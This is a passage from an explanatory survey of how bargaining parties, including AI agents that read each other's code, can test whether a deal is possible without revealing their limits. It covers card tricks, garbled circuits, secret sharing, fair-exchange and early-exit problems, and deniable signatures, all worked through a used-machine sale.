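In the simplest version, a device cooperates only with the exact devices it expects, so a harmless difference between two AI agents' code could prevent a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that responds to other programs' behavior rather than their exact code. It builds on Caspar Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates automatically with a small probability and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies its choice. Without the automatic cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program checks whether the others would disclose their information, then whether they would play their part in the agreed outcome. If they wouldn't, it punishes them. If the small probability is 1%, a party can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by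 using a different program. In rare cases, the program also discloses information to a party that doesn't reciprocate, or punishes one that would have cooperated.

An AI agent would have to show that the code it shares is the code that controls it, without exposing its principal's limit, which may be stored in the same place. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the strategy from the private information, or placing copies of both agents in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only permitted information, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They considered these abilities beyond the human institutions and AI systems of the time. An agent's commitments may also be encoded in a neural network's parameters, which another developer's agent may be unable to read.

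*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that last problem by writing strategies as source code, which a language model reads before writing its own code in response. The method worked in several simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but the agents in those tasks had no limits to hide. The language model's reading of the code is also only approximate, and no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do.

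Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, argue that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. They instead have each agent announce what it proposes to do, and the joint plan becomes binding only if every agent accepts it. The agents don't need to inspect each other's code, but their proposals are public, so an agent that fears looking weak has the same reason to hold back as in open bargaining.

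The parties also have to agree on which efficient outcome to support. Although neither side can misstate its limit any longer, they can still deadlock over how to divide the gain. If the seller's device accepts only a price of 95 and the buyer's accepts only 85, there is no sale, even though both prices lie within the overlap. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies failures of this kind and notes that earlier work on such programs had focused on the equilibria themselves.

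When an AI agent bargains for someone else, inspecting the agent proves only what its principal told it. A seller who would take 80 can instruct its agent to refuse anything below 95, and an inspection would correctly confirm that the agent's limit is 95. The machine's earnings records could expose the seller, but a limit that depends on the seller's preferences or patience leaves no record. The seller has the same reason to exaggerate its limit to the agent as it had to overstate it in a sealed bid.

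## Cryptographic protocols that replace the intermediary

Mediators, court clerks and blind-bidding companies all see the parties' figures, so the parties have to trust them to keep the figures secret. Cryptographic protocols let two parties compute the result between themselves, so that nobody holds both figures. The simplest of these protocols uses five playing cards.

### Two answers and five cards

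Suppose the seller and the buyer of the used machine want to know whether both would accept 90. Bert den Boer's five-card trick, from 1989, uses three black cards and two red ones with identical backs. Each side takes one red card and one black card, and the last black card lies face down between them. In the layout that *Confidentiality in a Card-Based Protocol Under Repeated Biased Shuffles* (Kim and Cetinkaya, 2025) describes, the seller places its pair face down on the left, red then black for yes or black then red for no. The buyer places its pair on the right, black then red for yes or red then black for no.

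| Seller | Buyer | Cards from left to right | Red cards, if the row were a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | red, black, black, black, red | Next to each other |
| Yes | No | red, black, black, red, black | Apart |
| No | Yes | black, red, black, black, red | Apart |
| No | No | black, red, black, red, black | Apart |

The parties then gather up the row and cut it, moving zero to four cards from the top to the bottom so that neither knows how many. Finally, they turn all five cards over. The first and last cards count as neighbours, and a cut doesn't change the order of the cards around a circle, so the two red cards are neighbours only if both sides said yes.

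In the other three cases, the cards form the same circle, with one black card between the two red cards on one side and two on the other. The cases differ only in where the row starts, and a random cut removes that difference. A buyer who said no therefore sees the same five arrangements, with the same probabilities, whether the seller said yes or no.

According to *Cyclic Equalizability of Words and Its Application to Card-Based Cryptography* (Shinagawa and Nuida, 2025), den Boer used the cards only to illustrate a protocol meant for computers. Card protocols have since become a small field. Crépeau and Kilian showed in 1994 that cards can compute any function, and *AND Protocols Using Only Uniform Shuffles* (2018) reports that later researchers solved den Boer's problem with four cards.

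The trick depends on a truly random cut. Kim and Cetinkaya point out that people who cut a pack tend to move at least one card, although a random cut should leave the pack unchanged a fifth of the time. Suppose people always move at least one card, and the buyer has said no and thinks the seller is equally likely to have said yes or no. If the cards come out as red, black, black, red, black, which is how they would have started if the seller had said yes, the buyer can be sure that the seller said no. The buyer learns the seller's answer this way a quarter of the time. Repeating the cut soon fixes this, and after three cuts the same arrangement moves the buyer's odds only from 50–50 to 52–48.

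### Sealed commitments

Negotiators who aren't in the same room can replace a face-down card with a sealed commitment, a cryptographic method that hides a value and prevents the sender from changing it later. A common way to make one is with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The seller joins its demand of 90 to a long random number, computes the code for the combined text, and sends the buyer only the code. To open the commitment, the seller reveals the demand and the random number, and the buyer checks that they produce the same code.

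The random number stops the buyer from computing the code for every price from 0 to 200 and looking for a match. The seller can't later claim it entered 95, because it would need to find a different input with the same code, which is also infeasible.

Commitments let two parties bid at the same time from a distance, since neither can adjust its bid after seeing the other's. But they can't compare their bids without opening them. If the seller has committed to 90 and the buyer to 60, opening the commitments produces no sale and shows the buyer that the seller would take 90, which is what the seller wanted to avoid by not proposing 90 openly. The buyer can also wait for the seller to open first, see the 90, and then refuse to open its own bid. Commitments are still useful in larger protocols for fixing each side's input before the computation starts.

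### One gate of a garbled circuit

Secure two-party computation lets two parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the problem of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Researchers also credit him with the garbled circuit, a general method for computing any function of two private inputs.

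The method breaks a calculation into small steps called gates. Each gate takes two yes-or-no inputs and produces one yes-or-no output. An AND gate produces yes only if both inputs are yes, so a single AND gate can do the work of the five cards:

1. The seller's computer makes up six random strings, called labels. Two stand for the seller's possible answers, two for the buyer's, and two for the possible results. Real labels are usually 128 binary digits long. In this example, the seller's yes is M9 and its no is Q4, the buyer's yes is H7 and its no is T2, and the result is X3 for "deal" and D5 for "no deal".
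2. For each of the four combinations of answers, the computer encrypts the correct result label, using the two answer labels together as the key.
3. The seller shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to the buyer, along with the label for its own answer. To the buyer, M9 and Q4 are both just random strings, so the label doesn't show whether the seller said yes or no.
4. The buyer obtains the label for its own answer through oblivious transfer, a procedure in which the buyer receives one of the seller's two strings. The seller doesn't learn which one, and the buyer learns nothing about the other.
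5. The buyer tries its two labels on all four rows. Only one row decrypts, and it contains a result label.
6. The buyer sends that label back, and the seller reveals what it means.

| Encrypted row | Labels that open it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M9 and T2 | D5 |
| 2 | M9 and H7 | X3 |
| 3 | Q4 and T2 | D5 |
| 4 | Q4 and H7 | D5 |

Suppose the seller says yes and sends M9. A buyer who says no holds T2, opens row 1 and finds D5. If the seller had said no, the buyer would have opened row 3 and also found D5. Because the seller shuffled the rows, the buyer can't infer the seller's answer from the position of the row that opened.

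The example also shows why the buyer must get only one of its two labels. With both T2 and H7, it could open rows 1 and 2 and learn the seller's answer, because the rows contain different results if the seller said yes and both contain D5 if the seller said no. But the buyer can't simply ask for H7, because this would tell the seller that the buyer's answer was yes.

Oblivious transfer can be done with public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. The buyer sends the seller two public keys but has the private key for only one of them. The seller locks T2 with one public key and H7 with the other, and sends both locked labels. The buyer can unlock only the label it wants, and the seller can't tell which one that is because the public keys look alike. To stop the buyer from making two working pairs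 of keys, the protocol requires the product of the two public keys to equal a number fixed in advance.

### Comparing two prices

A result label from one gate can serve as an input label for another, so the seller can build a larger circuit out of many small tables. The buyer works through it gate by gate but sees only random strings until the end.

Prices from 0 to 255 need eight binary digits. A circuit can compare two such prices by working from the last digit to the first and keeping a running answer on whether the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's demand. The answer starts as yes, so equal prices count as a deal. Where the two digits match, the answer stays the same. Where they differ, it becomes yes if the buyer's digit is 1 and no if the seller's is.

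For example, the seller's 80 is 01010000 in binary and the buyer's 100 is 01100100. The digits differ in three places. In the fours place, the buyer has the 1, so the answer is yes. In the sixteens place, the seller has it, so the answer changes to no. In the thirty-twos place, the buyer has it, so the answer changes back to yes. The remaining digits are the same, so the answer stays yes and there is a deal.

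Each digit requires one AND gate and a few XOR gates, which output yes when exactly one input is yes. A later improvement to the method eliminated the encrypted rows for XOR gates, so the comparison takes only eight small tables. The buyer also needs eight oblivious transfers, one for each digit of its bid.

To set a midpoint price, the circuit adds the two figures and halves the sum by dropping its last binary digit. It must also hide the price unless the comparison shows that a deal is possible, because each side could otherwise use the midpoint to work out the other's figure.

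### What the protocol has to hide

A secure protocol lets a party learn only what follows from its own input and the result. According to teaching slides from Stanford, anything an attacker learns from the real protocol could also have been learned if a trusted third party had done the calculation.

To prove that a protocol meets this standard, a cryptographer writes a program called a simulator, which uses only one party's input and the result to forge the messages that party receives. If a buyer said no, the simulator invents some labels, creates one row that the buyer can open to find a "no deal" label, and fills the other three rows with random strings. Without the labels to open the other rows, the buyer can't tell this table from a real one. Since the simulator didn't use the seller's answer, the real table can't have revealed it.

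The basic garbled circuit meets the definition only if both parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the instructions but may study the messages afterwards for clues. A dishonest seller could build a different table. For example, the seller could answer no, put D5 in row 3 and another label, D6, in row 4, and tell the buyer that both mean "no deal". The label the buyer sends back would then reveal the buyer's answer.

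One defence is for the seller to prepare many copies of the circuit. The buyer picks some at random, has the seller open them to check that they are correct, and uses the rest. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the buyer that the seller followed the instructions and reveals nothing else. Both defences require more computation.

The definition does not ensure that the inputs are true or limit what the result itself reveals. Whoever receives the result first may also be able to stop the protocol before the other side gets it.

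### Micali's trustees

The cryptographer Silvio Micali applied this kind of cryptography to bargaining in a US patent, *Ideal electronic negotiations* (Micali, 1997). He filed the application in 1996, two years before Cybersettle's inventors filed theirs. His "blind negotiation" is an agreement-only protocol. It guarantees that both sides are bound to trade if their figures meet, and that each side receives proof that no deal is possible if they don't.

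Micali expected the internet to make people even more reluctant to make a first offer. A seller could secretly use one buyer's offer to get better offers from others. Someone with no intention of buying could also find out a seller's true price and sell the information.

Micali couldn't assume that both the buyer and the seller were honest, so he added one or more trustees, who help with the calculation but don't see the figures. Each side splits its figure into shares and gives one to each participant. With a seller, a buyer and one trustee, the figure can be split so that any two shares reveal it but one alone reveals nothing.

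For example, the seller can split 80 by choosing a random number, such as 37, and adding it once, twice and three times to get shares of 117, 154 and 191. Someone who sees only the 117 can't tell whether it came from 80 and 37 or from 100 and 17. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, such as 257, so that every possible figure fits a single share equally well. The buyer could split 100 in the same way with the random number 51, giving shares of 151, 202 and 253.

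If a deal is possible, each participant adds its share of the seller's figure to its share of the buyer's. The three sums are 268, 356 and 444, or 11, 99 and 187 after wrapping around. They increase by 88 each time, so subtracting 88 from 11 gives −77, which wraps around to 180. Half of that is the midpoint price, 90. The participants find the price without reconstructing 80 or 100 from their shares. Checking whether a deal is possible takes more messages, because it involves multiplying shares as well as adding them.

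A trustee who conspires with the seller has two shares of the buyer's figure, which is enough to work it out. Micali suggests using more trustees, so that more of them would have to conspire.

The computation produces either a contract with both parties' signatures or the words "no deal". Micali uses the midpoint price but allows other formulas. He suggests, for example, that if the figures don't meet until a second round, the price could favour the party that has conceded more since the first round. Smartsettle ONE later adopted a similar rule.

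The international version of the patent, also called *Ideal electronic negotiations* (1997), includes a design with a single trustee. The buyer and seller can both turn any possible price into a code that the trustee can't read. In the machine sale, the buyer sends the trustee the code for its bid of 100. The seller sends the codes for every whole price from 80 to 200, adds 80 meaningless codes so that the list always has 201 entries, and shuffles them. The trustee finds the buyer's code in the list and announces that a deal is possible, without learning the price. But if the trustee passed the buyer's code to the seller, the seller could read the bid from it, so the parties still have to trust the trustee not to take sides.

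In another design, each side marks all the prices it would accept, and the computation reveals only those that both have marked. A seller might mark only a few high prices, hoping to get one of them. If the revealed prices have gaps between them, the trustees uncover the hidden marks in those gaps, and a seller who left them blank has to sell at a punishingly low price. This check wouldn't catch a seller who marked only a single price, such as 95.

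### What recent systems cost

In their textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek write that secure computation was mainly of theoretical interest in the 1980s but now supports real systems. Two recent experiments on negotiation show how much the resources required depend on what the parties compute.

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, tested AI agents that bargain over insurance and business purchases from their users' own devices. Before bargaining, the buyer's and seller's agents check whether their acceptable price ranges overlap. The check uses Paillier encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and gives only a yes or no. If the answer is no, the negotiation ends. The check took 120 milliseconds on a high-end device, in negotiations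 that averaged a little over half a second.

The full system's success rate was 87%, and Roy and Singh report that it fell by 8% when they removed the check. The check ends talks that couldn't have succeeded, so it may have raised the rate mainly by removing those talks from the count. The difference probably doesn't mean that the check produced more deals.

The rest of the negotiation reveals more than agreement. After a yes, the agents make open offers for up to ten rounds, each with a zero-knowledge proof that the offer is within the sender's range. The proof hides the limits, but the other agent sees every concession, including the ones it refuses. Roy and Singh acknowledge that a large first concession followed by smaller ones can reveal a limit, and that a quick reply suggests the terms are acceptable. A yes doesn't commit anyone to a price, so an agent able to repeat the check could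 probe for the other's limit. Roy and Singh ran 150 trials of each scenario, using public data on insurance costs and shipments, and say that the system still needs testing in real use.

Takashi Sakuma, Shun Okuhara and Akinori Kawachi studied the harder problem of reaching an agreement with many parts, in the conference proceedings *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (IEICE, 2025). The agents have to choose a set of items within a fixed budget, and each agent has its own private value for every item. The computation starts with a random set, then adds or removes one item at a time and keeps changes that raise the set's total value to the agents. In one version, it sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck.

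An earlier protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein hid the agents' individual values but showed them every set it tried and its total value, so agents could infer each other's preferences from the sequence. The protocol by Sakuma and colleagues reveals only the final agreement and its total value. With 17 agents, the version that sometimes accepts worse sets took 10,659 seconds (nearly three hours), compared with 677 seconds at the earlier protocol's level of privacy. It exchanged about 2.3 terabytes of data, compared with 71 gigabytes. With two agents, the timed steps took about a minute in total.

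All the programs ran on one laptop, so these times don't include sending data over a network. At one gigabit per second, 2.3 terabytes would take more than five hours to send. With 16 agents, generating random numbers inside the secure computation took about 70% of the measured time, so a faster way to generate them could reduce the running time considerably.

The protocol also still needs intermediaries. Three mediators run it, and two of them hold shares of the agents' values. Sakuma and colleagues assume that all three follow the instructions, and they note that the two with shares could recover all the private values if they colluded. The search doesn't check whether each agent prefers the final agreement to no agreement, either. An agent with a limit would need a final secret comparison that could result in "no deal".

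### Replacing a mediator in a game

Besides comparing figures, some mediators give each side private advice, which works only because neither side knows what the other was told.

Suppose two parties to a dispute can each hold firm or give way. If both give way, each gets 6. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. Without a mediator, in the symmetric equilibrium each side gives way two-thirds of the time and gets 4.67 on average. A mediator can do better by choosing at random, with equal probability, among "both give way", "only the first gives way" and "only the second gives way", and telling each side only its own part. A side told to give way knows the other is equally likely to give way or hold firm, so it expects 4 if it obeys and 3.5 if it holds firm. A side told to hold firm knows the other will give way, so it expects 7 if it obeys and 6 if it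 gives way. Both sides therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average.

Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It depends on secrecy, because a side that knew both had been advised to give way would hold firm and get 7 instead of 6.

In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin proved that two players can replace such a mediator with a cryptographic conversation before the game. The first player encrypts the three pairs of instructions and sends them in random order. The second player picks a pair, disguises its encryption so that the first player can't tell which pair it is, and adds a secret random number to the second player's instruction. The first player decrypts the pair, reads its own instruction, and sends back the other, which the random number hides. The second player subtracts the number to get its instruction.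 Each player then knows its own instruction and nothing about the other's beyond what its own implies. The players also have to prove, in zero knowledge, that they carried out the steps correctly.

The result assumes that neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption. If a player reads its instruction and then quits, the other player responds with the action that limits the quitter's payoff the most. In this game, that means holding firm, which leaves the quitter with at most 2. A player who expects this response does better by finishing the conversation.

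But this threat may not be credible. If the quitter holds firm, the other player gets 0 by carrying out the threat and 2 by giving way. Pavel Hubáček, Jesper Buus Nielsen and Alon Rosen proved in 2013 that, for some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats.

Cryptography could also replace the mediator in Fanning's model, who has to resist announcing some deals that both sides have accepted. In a secure computation, each side could enter its answer and a random number from 0 to 99. The program would add the two numbers, subtract 100 if the sum was 100 or more, and announce the deal only if both answers were yes and the result was below 79. If at least one side chose its number at random, the chance of an announcement after two acceptances would be 79%. Nobody would know when a deal had been withheld, which would remove the temptation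 to announce it.

However, the parties could run the computation again. With five attempts, two willing parties would almost certainly get their announcement, and the mediator's deliberate silence would have no effect. The parties would need a way to commit to a single attempt, which the cryptography doesn't provide.

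## Early exit and proof of an offer to outsiders

A secure computation hides both sides' figures until it produces a result, but it can't deliver that result to both sides at the same instant. The side that gets it first can learn of the other's secret concession and leave before the other learns anything. Signed offers create another risk, because the recipient may be able to prove to outsiders what the signer was willing to accept.

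### The side that learns first

In the garbled circuit described earlier, the buyer returns the result labels to the seller, who alone knows what they mean. Suppose the seller entered 80 and the buyer 100, and the circuit computes the midpoint price. The seller reads the labels, finds a price of 90, and works out that the buyer bid 100. An honest seller would then tell the buyer the price, but a dishonest one could stop replying, and the buyer would not learn it.

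To the buyer, this looks like a lost connection. When the two sides return to open bargaining, the seller asks for 98 and refuses to go lower. The buyer would rather pay 98 than lose the machine, so the seller can gain 18 instead of 10. The buyer doesn't know that it has given anything away, whereas after an open offer it would at least know that the seller had heard the offer.

In cryptography, fairness means that neither party learns the result unless the other does too. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) explains that the standard definition of security for two parties leaves fairness out, so a dishonest party can quit as soon as it has its own result.

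### Why two parties can't toss a fair coin

Suppose the buyer and seller want to toss a coin over a network to decide who pays for delivery. The seller puts a 0 or 1 in a sealed commitment, the buyer announces a 0 or 1, and the seller opens the commitment. If the numbers match, the seller pays. The seller knows the outcome before it opens the commitment, so when it is about to lose, it can claim that its computer crashed. If the buyer then settles the question by tossing its own coin, the seller pays a quarter of the time instead of half.

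The parties could toss many times and go by the majority. Quitting then changes the count by at most one toss, which matters only when the count is close. But Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no protocol removes the advantage of quitting early. If the protocol has *r* rounds and honest parties always agree on the outcome, one side can push the other's coin at least 1/(8*r* + 2) away from even odds, which is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds.

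The proof assigns each side a fallback at every point, the 0 or 1 it will use if it hears nothing more. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent, so with a fair coin they match only half the time. After the last message, they always match. Some message must therefore make the recipient's fallback more likely to match the sender's, and its sender knows more about the outcome than the recipient does. The sender can quit if it dislikes its own fallback. Cleve listed 4*r* + 1 simple strategies, almost all of this kind, and showed that their average effect is at least as large as the bound, so at least one must reach it. A cheat needs no unusual computing power, because it follows the protocol honestly until it quits.

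### Fair answers to yes-or-no questions

Cleve's result rules out a fair computation of XOR (yes if exactly one party says yes), because the XOR of two random answers is a coin toss. Gordon and colleagues showed that two parties can compute AND with complete fairness, and can also compare two numbers from a limited range. For two decades, cryptographers had assumed that only trivial functions could be computed fairly.

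The method for comparisons goes through the possible prices in increasing order. Adapted to the machine sale, it begins with an ordinary secure computation that prepares 200 slots for each side. All of a side's slots are blank except the one that matches its own figure, which holds the result. The computation splits each slot into two random-looking halves and gives one half to each side, so neither side can read any of the slots yet. In each round, the buyer sends the seller the missing half of the seller's next slot, and then the seller does the same for the buyer.

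If the seller demands 80 and the buyer bids 100, the seller finds 79 blanks and then learns in round 80 that there is a deal. The buyer learns this in round 100. If the seller quits while the buyer is still waiting, the buyer treats the seller as having demanded the number of the current round. If the buyer quits while the seller is still waiting, the seller treats the buyer as having bid one less than that number.

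| Who quits, and when | What the quitter knows | What the other side concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, in round 80 after reading its slot | There is a deal | Deal, because a demand of 80 is below the buyer's 100 |
| Seller, in round 50 | Nothing | Deal, as if the seller had demanded 50 |
| Buyer, in round 50 | Nothing | No deal, as if the buyer had bid 49 |
| Buyer, in round 101 | There is a deal | Deal, which the seller has known since round 80 |

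A seller that has learned of a deal can't hide it from the buyer by quitting. If the buyer is still waiting, its bid must be at least as high as the current round's number, so the rule gives the right answer. A buyer can't hide a failure from the seller either. If it bids 100 against a demand of 120, it learns in round 100 that there is no deal, and if it then quits, the seller concludes the same. Quitting before learning anything has the same effect as entering a different figure.

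The method needs only a small, fixed number of rounds for a yes-or-no answer to a fixed price, but comparisons need more rounds as the number of possible figures grows. At a twentieth of a second per round, 200 possible prices take ten seconds. Pricing the machine to the cent would take about 17 minutes, and settling a lawsuit to the nearest dollar in a range up to $1 million would take almost 14 hours. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) examines which other yes-or-no functions can be computed fairly.

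If the seller's computer fails in round 50, the buyer concludes that there is a deal, even if the seller had demanded 150, so the buyer's conclusion isn't a contract. Fairness guarantees only that a party that quits early gains no more than it could have by giving an honest intermediary a different figure.

### Adding a price

Complete fairness is impossible for the midpoint price. If a fair protocol existed, the parties could use it to toss a fair coin, which is impossible. The seller would enter 80 or 81 at random, and the buyer 100 or 101. They would call the result heads if the price ended in a half and tails if it was a whole number. The price would be 90, 90.50 or 91, and it would be 90.50 half the time.

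If the seller entered some other whole number, such as 70, the buyer's random choice would still make a half and a whole number equally likely. If no deal resulted, each side could go by its own figure, counting the seller's 81 and the buyer's 100 as heads and the other two as tails. The coin would therefore stay even whatever a cheat entered, giving the parties the coin toss that Cleve proved impossible.

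Negotiators can therefore have complete fairness with a fixed price but not with a midpoint, although a fixed price misses some possible deals. They could run the fair comparison first and then compute the midpoint. During the second step, a seller could still learn the price and quit, but the buyer would already know that the seller demanded no more than 100 and could hold out too.

Prices can have a weaker guarantee, partial fairness. Gordon and Katz (2008) showed in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* that it is possible for any function with few enough possible results, or few enough possible inputs from one party. A midpoint price on a scale of 0 to 200 qualifies.

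A protocol can make quitting less profitable by hiding when the real result arrives. In a second protocol by Gordon and colleagues, each side receives a result in every round, but the results come from made-up inputs until a secret, randomly chosen round. If one side quits, the other keeps the last result it received. The protocol is completely fair for some yes-or-no functions that the clock method can't handle. When the result is a price, the protocol could at best make quitting risky, because a seller who saw 90 in the fourth round wouldn't know whether it reflected the buyer's real bid.

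### Signatures and a third party in reserve

The parties also have to exchange signatures to make a deal binding, and the same problem arises there. If the seller has the buyer's signature on a contract at 90 but the buyer doesn't have the seller's, the seller can wait for a better offer. If someone offers 95, the seller can take it. Otherwise, it can hold the first buyer to 90.

Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues note in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (2003) that no two-party protocol of fixed length can prevent an unfair early exit. Whoever sends the last message already has everything it needs, so it can quit without sending it. If the exchange would be fair without that message, the parties can drop it from the protocol, and the same argument then applies to the message before it.

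An older method releases both signatures a little at a time, so that a party that quits early is only slightly ahead. Chen, Kudla and Paterson (2004) point out in *Concurrent Signatures* that a party with a much faster computer may be able to use that slight lead to work out the rest of the other's signature alone. A party that stops receiving messages also can't tell whether the other has given up or is signing with someone else, as Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie observe in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*.

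Most practical designs therefore keep a trusted third party, or arbitrator, in reserve. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, call this approach optimistic because the arbitrator acts only if somebody cheats or crashes. *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting* describes the usual steps. Alice sends Bob a partial signature, which he can check but can't yet use. Bob does his part, and Alice sends her full signature. If she refuses, Bob sends the arbitrator the partial signature and evidence that he did his part, and the arbitrator converts the partial signature into a full one.

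A similar arrangement could protect the bidding. The secure computation would first give each side a locked copy of the result and any signed contract, which only the arbitrator could unlock. A seller who quit then would have learned nothing about the result. Once both sides had their copies, they would open the result for each other. If the seller read the price and vanished, the buyer could take its copy to the arbitrator, who would always send the contents to both sides. In a dispute, the arbitrator would learn the price but not the two bids.

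Calling in the arbitrator costs time and money, so an honest party usually waits a while first. Chadha and colleagues proved that in every fair protocol of this type that also lets each side avoid waiting forever, the waiting party gives the other an advantage. Their example is a stockbroker who commits to sell shares at a set price and receives the buyer's commitment. While the buyer waits for the final message, the broker looks for cheaper shares. If she finds none, she tells the arbitrator that the buyer never replied, and cancels.

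### Deposits

The parties can also penalize early exit. Each side leaves a deposit with an escrow agent, or with a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly), and loses it to the other side if it fails to send its next message by a deadline. Either side could claim that the other stopped first, so in a dispute the party accused of stopping has to send the missing message to the agent or the program, which can check it.

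In the machine sale, a seller who learns that the buyer bid 100 can gain up to 10 more than the midpoint price would give it, so a deposit of more than 10 removes the incentive to exit early. But the parties have to set the deposit before they know each other's bids. On a scale of 0 to 200, half the gap between the bids could be as much as 100, which is more than the agreed price of the machine. The information may also be worth more to a party that expects to bargain with the same opponent for years. A forfeited deposit compensates the buyer, but the seller still knows the bid. An honest party whose connection fails also loses its deposit.

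One proposal for trading digital coins has traders lock up their coins before the comparison. If two orders match, the result contains everything either trader needs to complete the exchange alone, so neither can back out once both have it. But a trader who gets the result first can still quit and leave the other unaware of the match. The design therefore also needs a guarantee that both traders or neither get the result, or deposits to deter quitting.

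### Offers that only the recipient can verify

An ordinary digital signature convinces anyone who sees it, so a recipient can use a signed offer against the sender. Liskov and Micali's *Online-Untransferable Signatures* gives the example of a job applicant, Alice, who shows Stanford a signed offer from Berkeley to get a better one. A party that cares about its reputation for resolve could be harmed more if a future opponent sees its offer than if a rival bidder does.

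A secure computation can accidentally produce the same kind of proof. If both sides sign their messages, a buyer who has learned the result can publish the signed record along with its figure and the random numbers it used. Anyone can then repeat the buyer's part of the calculation and confirm the price, which reveals what the seller entered.

A non-transferable offer convinces its recipient but can't serve as proof to anyone else. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) shows how to make one. Alice proves to Bob that "either the statement is true, or I am Bob", where being Bob means knowing Bob's secret key. Bob knows that he didn't write the proof, so he believes the statement. An outsider, Cindy, has no reason to believe it, because Bob could have written the proof himself.

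Their method relies on a sealed commitment with a trapdoor. In many proofs, the prover has to commit to a value before hearing the verifier's random question, because a prover who could change the value afterwards could fake the proof. Suppose the buyer is making an offer to the seller. In a toy version, the seller's secret key is 3 and its public key is 2³, or 8. To commit to 4, the buyer picks a random number, such as 2, computes 2⁴ × 8² = 1,024, and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 12. The seller, knowing the secret key, can open the same commitment as a 1 with the random number 3, because 2¹ × 8³ is also 1,024. With keys of realistic size, the buyer can't do this, so the commitment binds the buyer but not the seller.

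A proof that the seller could have forged protects the buyer from a seller who wants to show a refused offer to rivals or later opponents. It works even if the seller hands over its secret key, since the seller could still have forged the proof. It can fail if the seller and an outsider created the key together and each kept half, because the seller couldn't have forged the proof alone and the outsider would have reason to believe it. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest making the seller first prove that it knows its own key.

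Liskov and Micali describe another attack, on schemes in which the recipient checks a signature through a live exchange. Alice relays messages between Berkeley and Stanford, so that Stanford in effect checks the signature itself. Their remedy requires recipients to register keys before they start working with the outsider.

Liskov and Micali point out that a recipient who can't prove an offer to outsiders can't prove it to a court either. A designated-verifier signature therefore suits a tentative offer better than a binding one.

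### Signing without exposing the other side

In 1999, Garay and colleagues combined the two properties. Their private contract signature convinces only its recipient at first, but the signer or a named third party can convert it into an ordinary signature. The recipient can verify in advance that the third party has this power. The two sides exchange private signatures, then ordinary ones. If one side stops halfway, the other asks the third party to convert the private signature it received. According to a summary by the French laboratory LSV, the side making the request must also hand over its own ordinary signature, so the third party can complete the contract for both.

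Garay and colleagues call a signing protocol abuse-free if neither party can ever prove to an outsider that it has the power to complete or cancel the contract. In the machine sale, a seller partway through signing at 90 couldn't prove to a rival buyer that the first buyer was committed. The protection ends once the contract is complete, because each side then holds an ordinary signature that it can show to anyone. The protection also depends on the third party. Researchers later checked the protocol with software that explores possible sequences of messages and found that a negligent or corrupt third party could make it unfair or open to abuse. The victim couldn't hold the third party to account, although the protocol was designed to allow this.

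Abuse-freeness doesn't remove the advantage over a party that waits. Chadha and colleagues' stockbroker can still delay and then cancel, but she can't show anyone else the buyer's commitment as proof.

The concurrent signatures of Chen and colleagues need no special third party. The first signer picks a secret called a keystone and computes its hash, the short code used in sealed commitments. Each party then signs its half of the deal, building that hash into a signature that either of them could have produced, so outsiders can't tell who signed what. When the first signer releases the keystone, both signatures become binding at once, because the keystone shows that the hash came first and that each signature could have come only from its true signer.

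The keystone holder decides when, or whether, to release the keystone and make both signatures binding. Before releasing it, the holder can show it to an outsider along with the other side's signature, so the scheme isn't abuse-free. Chen and colleagues recommend the scheme where the holder has to reveal the keystone to benefit from the deal. For instance, if the buyer holds it, the seller can demand it when the buyer comes to collect the machine, which makes the buyer's promise to pay binding too.

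Who should hold the keystone also depends on who needs protection. In the paper's example, a builder signs a bid for a bridge contract and keeps the keystone. The customer might want to show the bid to a competitor to get a lower price, but the competitor would have no reason to believe it was genuine. If the customer held the keystone, the customer could prove to anyone that the bid was genuine.

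### When outsiders believe a leak

None of these methods stops a recipient from telling people about an offer. Jakobsson and colleagues assume that Cindy doesn't trust Bob, and note that if she did, she could take his word for the statement without seeing a proof. A seller with a reputation for honesty can tell the next buyer "the last one offered me 90", and the next buyer may well believe it.

Deniability makes true and false claims harder to tell apart. *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures* (Damgård, Haagh and colleagues) describes Off-the-Record, a deniable messaging system that leaves no record that could later convince a third party of what someone sent. A buyer can then deny an offer it made, but a seller can also invent an offer, and the buyer can't use the record to disprove it. Outsiders have to judge the claim by the seller's motives and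 past honesty, so deniability protects the buyer only to the extent that they doubt the seller.

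## AI mediators and negotiators in protected hardware

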